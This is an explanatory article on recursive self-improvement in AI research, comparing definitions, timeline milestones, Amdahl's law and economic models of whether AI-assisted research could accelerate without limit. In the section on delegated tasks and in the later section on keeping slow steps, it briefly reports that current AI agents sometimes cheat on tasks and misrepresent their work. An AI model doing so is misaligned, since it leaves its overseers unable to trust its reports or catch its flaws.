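# Recursive self-improvement and superintelligence timelines: how changes in organisations enter forecasts of AI progress

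## What do recursive self-improvement, takeoff and superintelligence timelines mean?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. For decades it was a thought experiment, but by 2026 the leading AI companies were using their own models for much of the programming behind new models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put Claude's share of its newly merged code at 80%, as Salvaggio reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Forecasts of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, depend heavily on whether this help speeds up AI progress and whether the gains then compound. Forecasters use the same terms to discuss these questions but often mean different things by them.

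### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's term

The argument goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean this purely as a warning.

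Good's "unquestionably" is doubtful, because a machine might be able to design a better machine even as each improvement becomes harder than the last. His argument needs the premise that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which the philosopher David Chalmers identified in 2010 and called the proportionality thesis. (Cunningham's survey *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this wording.) Economists have since raised the same objection. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the process has to wait for something that AI cannot supply.

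Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it, according to Cunningham and colleagues. He had in mind a "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself. He argued in a December 2008 blog post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, that a process good at improving other processes will either level off or "FOOM" (improve at a runaway pace) once it is applied to itself, and that progress at a human pace is the least likely outcome. Some readers saw nothing new in this. One commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias replied that Moore's law, the decades-long growth in the number of transistors on a chip, already came from computing that improved itself.

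That disagreement continues, partly because events have not closely matched what Yudkowsky described. At an AI company in 2026, people and many copies of the current model work together on its successor, and it is hard to say which part of this arrangement is the "self" in "self-improvement".

### Competing definitions

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham are researchers at METR, a nonprofit that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems. They wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven other economists. In a note about the paper, they sorted current uses of "recursive self-improvement" by how much feedback each one requires.

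| Meaning of RSI | What has to happen | Users named in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Any feedback | AI models contribute to improving AI models | Andrej Karpathy (AI researcher), Dwarkesh Patel (podcaster), Elon Musk, the forum LessWrong |
| Faster-than-exponential growth | The feedback is strong enough that the growth rate itself keeps rising | Nathan Lambert (AI researcher) |
| Full autonomy | An AI system designs and develops its own successor without people | Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (Anthropic) |

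Some writers keep the phrase and add an adjective. Clark distinguished "maximalist" RSI, which is full autonomy, from "prosaic" RSI, in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up and the gains compound. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes here for himself, draws a similar line in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron tools to produce more iron and stronger alloys. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own, which as far as he knows has never happened. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 preprints for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) and complain that computer scientists use terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" for very different ambitions, from a model that revises its own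 answer to a system that conducts AI research.

People can agree about the evidence and still differ on whether it shows RSI, because they define the term differently. In November 2026 METR estimated, with wide uncertainty, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. That counts as RSI under the any-feedback definition. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion in it but almost none of strong recursion, because he suspects that human researchers still specify most of the tasks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz titled his account *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (R&D is research and development), which implies that he thinks RSI proper is still to come.

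Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists in all, gave up on RSI as a technical term for this reason. They define four things separately:

- A *feedback loop* exists when the outputs of a system today return as its inputs tomorrow. Most technologies have some.
- *R&D automatability* means that AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost.
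- *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems are enough to accelerate AI progress with no growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or the computing power ("compute") used for training.
- An *intelligence explosion* means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

They build their analysis on self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation would be a poor substitute because it can happen without acceleration. A company could hand all its research to AI and then see progress slow as good ideas ran out. Acceleration can also happen while people still do part of the work. The condition about outside inputs matters just as much, because growth in staff and chips could speed up progress even if AI contributed nothing. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total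 stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. So the economists ask what would happen if staff and chips stayed fixed. In their simplest model, progress then accelerates if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability) raises the rate of further improvements by more than 1%.

Their definition of an intelligence explosion is stricter than the usual one. Most forecasters use the phrase for a finite acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

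### Timelines, takeoff speeds and milestones

A timeline is an estimate of when a milestone arrives. A takeoff speed is an estimate of how fast AI progresses from one milestone to a later one. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to take over programming in 2028, but one expects superintelligence six months later and the other expects it ten years later. Their timelines for superintelligence differ only because they disagree about takeoff speed. When forecasters include RSI, it is usually as a reason to expect a short gap between the two milestones.

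People also measure takeoff in different ways. Tom Davidson, in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test under which takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and "fast" otherwise. According to the Darden School of Business, the economist Anton Korinek uses "AI takeoff" to mean the moment when AI systems begin to create more intelligent successors.

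Milestones vary even more. Several of the best-known come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the group's coding milestone, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the next two. Other forecasters use events in the world as milestones. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six kinds of target, from a particular capability to the death of everyone.

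| Milestone | Definition | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than give up AI for coding | AI Futures Project |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | AI Futures Project |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | AI Futures Project |
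| AI R&D with no human involved | An AI system could plausibly build its own successor autonomously | Jack Clark |
| ASI | AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | *AI 2027* |
| Explosive growth | Gross world product grows by more than 30% a year | Tom Davidson |
| Point of no return | Human decisions can, for practical purposes, no longer change the outcome | Mowshowitz |

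Two people can name different years without disagreeing, because they may be forecasting different milestones. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Cunningham's survey, defines three levels of automation in a field. AI reaches "adequacy" when it can just barely keep the field going without people, "parity" when removing the AI would slow the field more than removing all the humans, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would raise productivity. Read literally, Clark's milestone requires only adequacy, since an AI that built its successor slowly and badly would still qualify. SAR is closer to parity with the world's best researchers, so one person's earlier date for Clark's milestone doesn't contradict another's later date for SAR.

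The same people will give different odds for different milestones. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all thought that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, but gave TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their SAR forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so someone who expects a long pause could name a later year and still accept their reasoning. When forecasters name a single year, many are giving a median, the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The same person could therefore say both "it could happen in 2027" and "my median is 2030". Mowshowitz, however, does disagree with the AI Futures Project, because he gives SAR a less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027.

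Forecasters rely on two measures in particular to judge how advanced AI is. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI computes by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale for comparing models over time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched that score.

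METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%, measured by the time a skilled human would need. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the historical doubling time of this horizon at around 210 days. In April 2026, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported two AI Futures Project members' estimates of the current doubling time as 4 and 4.5 months. The endpoint of the trend is harder to estimate because, as Lifland and colleagues concede, it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would.

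### Capability takeoff and institutional takeoff

Both measures track what models can do on tests. A *capability takeoff* is a rapid acceleration in what the best AI systems can do, and it should appear as a steeper line on the ECI or a shorter doubling time. An *institutional takeoff* is a separate, rapid acceleration in how fast companies, governments and other organisations reorganise their work around AI. The second term is a working label with no established use. Researchers more often discuss the subject as adoption, economic growth, or diffusion, which is the spread of a technology into regular use across organisations.

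Common definitions of takeoff combine advances in AI capability with changes in society. The textbook chapter *1.6 Takeoff* describes takeoff speed as how quickly AI systems become dramatically more powerful and cause major societal changes. The advances and the societal changes could happen years apart. McKinsey notes that general-purpose technologies also need new infrastructure, new rules, capital and people willing to change how they work, and that earlier ones took decades to deliver their full benefits. Davidson measures capability by counting the tasks that AI *could* readily automate, whereas Christiano measures what the world economy has actually produced. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* also uses economic data. It compares recent figures with simulations and describes evidence as strong only when a figure reaches the 95th percentile of the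 simulated range. Such a tracker could show nothing unusual for some time after a capability takeoff had begun.

AI companies also don't use AI for everything it could do. AC and SAR are both defined by what a company *would* rather do, so a company could meet both definitions without dismissing anyone. Cunningham and colleagues similarly write that R&D may be automatable while people go on doing it, because of slow diffusion or regulation.

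Changes in AI companies, in firms that use AI and in governments affect AI development differently. AI companies can give more of their research to AI, which directly affects the next model. Firms that use AI can redesign their work around it. Many large firms have barely started, judging by the remarks collected in Mowshowitz's *AI #193*, but their spending gives AI companies revenue to buy more chips and data. Governments can change their rules, for example by requiring outside audits. In the United States, such requirements are slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and bargaining in Congress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Rules may slow AI development, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that political and regulatory limits could hold back deployment even where the technical conditions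 for acceleration exist.

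## How could the way an AI company works speed up AI progress?

An AI company uses each model in the everyday research that produces the next one. Staff give tasks to AI agents, models that can run code and work through a task on their own. The company then writes and runs more experiments and finds more algorithmic improvements. Those improvements make the next model better, and the company immediately uses that model in its own research. Any of these steps can fail, and one weak step holds back the rest.

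### From a delegated task to a better model

As researchers delegate more work to AI, their job becomes choosing goals and checking results. Anthropic's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then began pasting in snippets from chatbots. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they were giving agents a goal and leaving them to work for hours, and the agents sometimes delegated to other agents.

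This step fails when agents can't do the task or staff can't rely on their reports. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Somebody therefore has to check the results. At Anthropic, human code review became a new bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code, so an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it merges. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which people had missed.

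The next step is running more experiments. A typical experiment trains a small model with one thing changed and compares the result with the original. Agents make experiments easier to write, but running them still takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If agents write ten times as many experiments and the company has no more chips, most of them will wait in a queue.

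Agents use computing power that could otherwise go to experiments, so a company has to decide how much to give them. If it gives them too much, they will have nothing to run their experiments on. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference (running models to write code) grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI doesn't give the starting share, so the current share could still be small. The company also cautions that such figures track adoption and don't measure research progress on their own.

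More experiments should then lead to more improvements, but METR (2026) considers the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) start from a common observation that agents contribute to frontier research but pick only the low-hanging fruit. They compare an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, the harvest jumps once, and adding more robots does little.

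A company can affect how much AI speeds up progress by choosing which research to automate. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to verify, such as making a finished model run faster, and less where verification takes more, such as designing a new architecture. Suppose training depends on two algorithms that each use half of the compute, and AI improves only one. Even if that one comes to need almost no compute, total compute falls by only half, so overall efficiency only doubles. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. For example, code that already runs a chip at 50% efficiency can get at most twice as good. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which stalls unless AI starts to speed up the harder parts as well. They leave open how companies choose what to automate.

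Improvements from small experiments also have to work in a full-size model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave AI agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% in about a week. But the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Full-size training is also slow. Chan and colleagues put some current runs at three months or more, and a company that finds improvements faster still has to wait for the run to finish.

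The last step is putting the new model to work. People worry more about software than about hardware because a company can give its researchers a better model almost immediately, whereas better chips usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6 to diagnose failures, run experiments and interpret results while the company was still testing it. OpenAI also credits the model with making several efficiency gains on its own. Such gains let the company run more agents on the same chips. However, redeployment does little to speed up research if the new model has improved mainly at other things. The company may also have to hold the model back for safety testing, or need the chips for paying customers.

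### Task speed-up, research output and AI progress

A claim that AI makes work "ten times faster" may refer to one task, a company's research output or AI progress as a whole. The speedup is usually smaller for research output than for a single task, and smaller again for AI progress as a whole.

A *task speed-up* compares the time one piece of work takes with and without AI. Anthropic describes an upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken two to three days of work, so the speed-up was roughly tenfold. Anthropic picked this example, and it may not be typical. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos Preview rewrote the code for training a small AI model so that the code ran about 52 times as fast. That figure measures how good the result was, not a task speed-up, and Anthropic warns against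 reading it as a real-world training speed-up.

*Uplift in research output* is the factor by which a company produces more useful research. It differs from the uplift in one person's output, which Anthropic's research staff put at around four in a March 2026 poll (the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower). Cunningham and colleagues point out that research output tends to rise by less than the uplift on human tasks, because labour is only part of what goes into research. If everyone works four times as fast but the company has the same number of chips for experiments, it won't produce four times as much research.

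The *AI progress multiplier* is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI assistance than without it. It is often smaller still, because some progress comes from training on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year and training compute four- to fivefold. If efficiency grows threefold and compute fourfold, their product grows twelvefold a year. If AI then doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency grows ninefold a year, and with compute growth unchanged, the product grows 36-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits compounding growth, that is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

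### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer architecture, explains why making some tasks much faster can make a whole project only modestly faster. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the overall speed-up is 1/((1−*p*)+*p*/*s*). In a 100-day research project, for example, agents might help with 80 days of work, such as coding and analysis, while people spend the other 20 choosing what to try and checking the results.

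| Change to the project | Days of agent work | Days of human work | Total days | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| Agents work 10 times as fast | 8 | 20 | 28 | 3.6 |
| Agents work 100 times as fast | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| Agents work 10 times as fast and the human part halves | 8 | 10 | 18 | 5.6 |

Speeding up 80% of the work in a 100-day project tenfold cuts it to 28 days, making it about 3.6 times as fast. People account for 20 of those days, so the company gains more by halving the time they take than by making its agents another ten times faster. Even if agents did 95% of the work instantly, the rest would take five days at human speed, so the project would be at most 20 times as fast.

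The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the work stays the same, which won't quite be true. Staff who used to choose carefully among ten ideas might instead have agents test all ten, if there are enough chips, which would save some days of human work. The human work could also grow if agents' work takes longer to check than a colleague's did.

### Ball's workforce argument

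In February 2026, Dean Ball predicted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that the effective workforce of each leading AI company would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, within a year or two. Almost all the new workers would be AI agents. He reasoned that AI research consists largely of finding optimisations, running experiments and building software, that much of this is programming, and that models already program well. He also relied on the companies' stated plans. OpenAI was then planning for hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states the aim of building an automated AI researcher.

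There are probably enough chips for a workforce of that size. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of AI research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would be equivalent to that of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than current systems. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, much of which serves customers.

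The gains from so many workers are harder to estimate. Ball imagines a company with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for gains within the current approach to AI and 200 look for new approaches. He starts from an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human-driven research makes each company's use of compute about four times as efficient every year. If gains scaled in proportion to researchers, ten times the workforce would make it 40 times as efficient each year. Ball thinks this unlikely, since human researchers may already have been finding most of the practical gains. Perhaps automation would only double the yearly gain to eightfold, or raise it by a fifth to 4.8-fold. In his most pessimistic case, there are no extra gains to find, and the company only reaches the same ones sooner.

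The 200 people looking for new approaches could test their ideas much faster. But models rarely come up with good research ideas, and some research directions need data from the physical world that agents can't collect. If computing power stays scarce, people will also keep competing for it, and Ball expects this office politics to be much harder to automate than coding. A workforce a hundred times larger could therefore speed up progress by anything from a little to an enormous amount.

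### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

In his March 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff. He argues that recursive self-improvement needs a closed loop in which each model improves the next by more than the last one did, with no loss of efficiency. He expects friction to prevent any of these conditions from being met, and progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

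One source of friction is that agents can automate only a narrow kind of research. They are good at improving a single score, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once. In post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of data, Lambert attributes over 90% of the difficulty to gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse elsewhere. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about AutoML, a family of methods for finding model designs automatically, but it never changed his job. The comparison is limited because today's agents can also write and debug code, and Lambert himself expects them to do more than AutoML did.

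Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel. A researcher with three or four agents gets much more done. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Agents built on similar models also tend to propose similar solutions, so adding more brings repetition. The intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments would then limit progress. Lambert adds that human leaders will keep control of research budgets worth billions of dollars, though he thinks this will slow progress only slightly.

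Lambert still thought 2026 would feel like a huge step, and that AI might soon be able to replace most remote workers by the loose standard people often use for artificial general intelligence. He expects companies to automate engineering and then basic model research, but he doesn't see a simple route from there to the discovery of new approaches to AI. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. That doesn't refute his view if the doubling was a one-off, but a run of further doublings would be much harder to reconcile with it.

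### Redesigning the slow steps

A reader of Interconnects asked Lambert whether the friction in his argument is fixed or "just today's bottleneck". Companies can reorganise. Anthropic suggests that organisations may get better at spotting and fixing bottlenecks, and that this may become their most important skill. In Lambert's example, an agent could divide the work into 300 tasks so that no person has to, though Lambert anticipates this and says the models will soon hit the same problem. Chan and colleagues suggest ways around the slow steps that don't involve people. Companies could learn to predict more from small experiments, or keep improving a model after its initial training instead of waiting for a new one.

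Each redesign of this kind brings a gain, but the gains compound only if companies can keep finding new redesigns. In the 100-day project, if people still need 20 days for their part, agents can make the work at most five times as fast. If each new model halved the human part, that limit would rise from five times to 10, then 20, then 40. Anthropic argues that acceleration would compound even if Claude never became good at choosing research directions, because each person would steer far more work. That seems too strong unless each new model also needs less steering than the last. Lambert in effect expects the human part to stop shrinking soon. Anthropic reports early signs that Claude's research judgement is improving, though its main test used moments when the human researcher had taken a wrong turn.

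A company may also want to keep some slow steps. Human review takes time, but it helps a company find out when an agent has cheated or a model has a dangerous flaw. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to catch such problems.

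## How strong must the feedback be to keep accelerating?

AI can speed up research a great deal without making progress accelerate for long. If a company's agents doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, but the remaining problems then got harder as fast as the agents got better, progress would stay at the doubled pace. For progress to keep accelerating with the same staff and chips, each round of improvements would have to add research capacity faster than the problems get harder. Economists modelled this balance long before anyone applied the model to AI.

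### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. When Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, *A* stands for algorithmic efficiency and *L* for research labour. In its usual form, the equation is:

*dA/dt* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the amount by which efficiency rises per unit of time. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make improvements twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, they make them only about 1.4 times as fast, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for one another. The other exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a team of fixed size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, it would add the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking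 percentage of the total.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, *L*^λ / *A*^β. If β is above zero, a team of fixed size makes slower progress as efficiency rises, so growth stays steady only if research labour keeps growing. This fits the record in fields such as agriculture and computer hardware, where steady progress has taken more and more researchers.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, or *r*. If research effort grows 10% a year, efficiency can grow about 20% a year when *r* is 2, but only about 5% when *r* is 0.5. As long as progress has been fairly steady, researchers can therefore estimate *r* by dividing the historical growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort.

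### When AI does all the research

Now suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does. The company has a fixed number of chips, so if it makes its models twice as efficient, it can run twice as many copies, and its research labour *L* doubles along with *A*. Replacing *L* with *A* in the growth rate (and leaving out a constant) gives *A*^λ / *A*^β, or *A*^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises with efficiency only if λ is larger than β, which means *r* is above 1.

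Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. With β set to 1, later doublings would take the following times.

| *r* | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 10.3 months | 23.7 months | 8.9 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
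| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 0.5 months | 1.4 years |

At *r* = 0.7, each doubling of efficiency takes 23% longer than the last, even if a company hands all of its research to AI. At *r* = 1.4, each doubling takes about a quarter less time than the last, and efficiency rises 512-fold in under a year and a half.

Substituting *A* for *L* is harder to justify if *A* measures training efficiency, as it does in existing estimates of *r* for AI research. A better training method gives the company a smarter model for the same compute, rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. The assumption could also be too cautious, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) regards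 the case where the company gets more copies as something of a lower bound, since it could always work on making its models smarter if that helped more.

### Estimates of r

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) finds that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing, which puts *r* above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill got a similar result in 2025 using data from three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, as Chan and colleagues report, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one of them as low as 0.38.

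Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Across the subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so the growth rate rises in line with *A*^0.39. Each doubling of efficiency makes growth about 1.31 times as fast. After 8.5 doublings, growth is ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Because each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, the 8.5 doublings take about a year and a half in total. The calculation ignores any shortage of compute or data and assumes that *r* stays constant. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because physical limits will stop progress.

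The λ of 1.40 used as an input looks odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers *more* than doubles the rate of discovery. Ord, in setting out Jones's model, takes λ to be at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. With the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17 if λ were 1, and more than three and a half years if λ were 0.5. These figures come from rerunning Chan and colleagues' method and do not appear in their paper. So even with a correct estimate of *r*, the forecast of a year and a half would be very uncertain.

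There are other reasons to distrust the estimates. The data come from years in which companies were rapidly adding compute, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on bigger training runs. Correcting for this would lower *r*. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better ways of using tools, and counting these could raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by the number of authors publishing in a field, which could make their estimate too high or too low. Economists have checked equations like Jones's against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

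According to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model of RSI and found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Smith counts this as evidence against an explosion. It is some evidence, but ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, and Ho and Whitfill's estimates already include a β of about 1. β would have to be larger than λ to rule out acceleration.

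### The condition for partly automated research

People still do much of the research at AI companies. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues therefore set out a condition that doesn't require full automation. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three numbers is above 1:

- the returns to research effort, *r*;
- the elasticity of research effort to AI capabilities, meaning the percentage by which research effort rises when capabilities rise by 1%;
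- the elasticity of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency, meaning the percentage by which capabilities rise when efficiency rises by 1%.

The numbers multiply because each gain passes around the loop, from algorithms to models to research effort and back to algorithms. If the product is 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency eventually brings a further gain of about 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the effect dies away. If the product is above 1, each further gain is larger than the last.

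Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the ECI, on a scale where each extra point multiplies capabilities by the same factor. Across models, each doubling of training compute is associated with about 4.5 more points, an elasticity of 6.5. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. They set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, staff and computing power have each grown roughly threefold a year.

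If *r* is 1, research effort has to double every time efficiency doubles just to keep progress steady. A doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 points, so each point has to increase research effort by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5, the number of points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of *e*). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

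Nobody has published a direct measurement of that effect, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from the previous two years. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later put their own uplift at around fourfold. A rise from no uplift to fourfold over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. Multiplying the unrounded figure of 0.087 by 6.5 gives 0.56. For the product to reach 1, the uplift over those 16 points would have had to be almost twelvefold.

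This result depends heavily on two uncertain inputs.

| Uplift over 16 ECI points | *r* | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1 | 0.28 |
| Fourfold | 1 | 0.56 |
| Twofold | 1.9 | 0.54 |
| Fourfold | 1.9 | 1.07 |

Only the row with a fourfold uplift and an *r* of 1 uses the paper's own inputs. The other rows apply its formula to different inputs to show how much the result depends on them. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, and it measures people's output, not the company's research output. If *r* is 1, a product of 0.28 is therefore at least as plausible as 0.56. However, with an *r* of 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, a fourfold uplift would put the product just over the threshold. Combining the two sets of figures is only approximate, because Ho and Whitfill count only labour as research effort, while Cunningham and colleagues also count computing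 power.

Estimates of algorithmic progress are just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates for all stages of training combined, one of 3.5-fold growth a year and the other of tenfold. If research effort triples each year, these imply an *r* of about 1.1 and 2.1 respectively.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. If the first eight of the 16 points had brought a 1.5-fold uplift and the next eight had brought the rest, each later point would have added about 12%, for a product of 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is probably increasing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Their calibration also leaves out the slower loop through revenue and investment, and it doesn't show whether skills outside AI research would improve as fast.

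A product below 1 can still speed up progress considerably. If staff and chips keep growing at a steady rate, feedback with a product of 0.56 eventually makes algorithmic efficiency grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback (1 / (1 − 0.56)). With a product of 0.28, it grows about 1.4 times as fast. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before could therefore be right even if the company was still below the threshold. Ball reports in Hyperdimensional that some sceptics attribute the growth in Anthropic's capabilities to even faster growth in spending on compute. If they are right, the feedback could be weaker still.

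### Why Naam's estimate is lower

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That corresponds to a product of only 0.1 to 0.2, although his chart of the feedback's strength cites Cunningham and colleagues' paper as its model. The gap most likely comes from how research effort responds to better models, because the two ways of estimating that response give very different answers.

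The calibration that produced 0.56 relies on what staff say about their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a method based on company spending. A company that spends well will spend more on inputs that contribute more, so the share of its research budget spent on running AI models indicates how much AI contributes. By 2023 estimates, a model that scores one ECI point higher is worth about as much as 16–35% more copies of the existing model. If running models took up 10% of the research budget, one more point would add about 1.5–3% to research effort. With the other inputs unchanged, the product would be 0.1 to 0.2, and the feedback would be too weak by a factor of 5 to 10.

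This range matches Naam's, so he may well have used inputs like these, but others would also fit. For instance, an uplift of only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the 16 points would give the same product.

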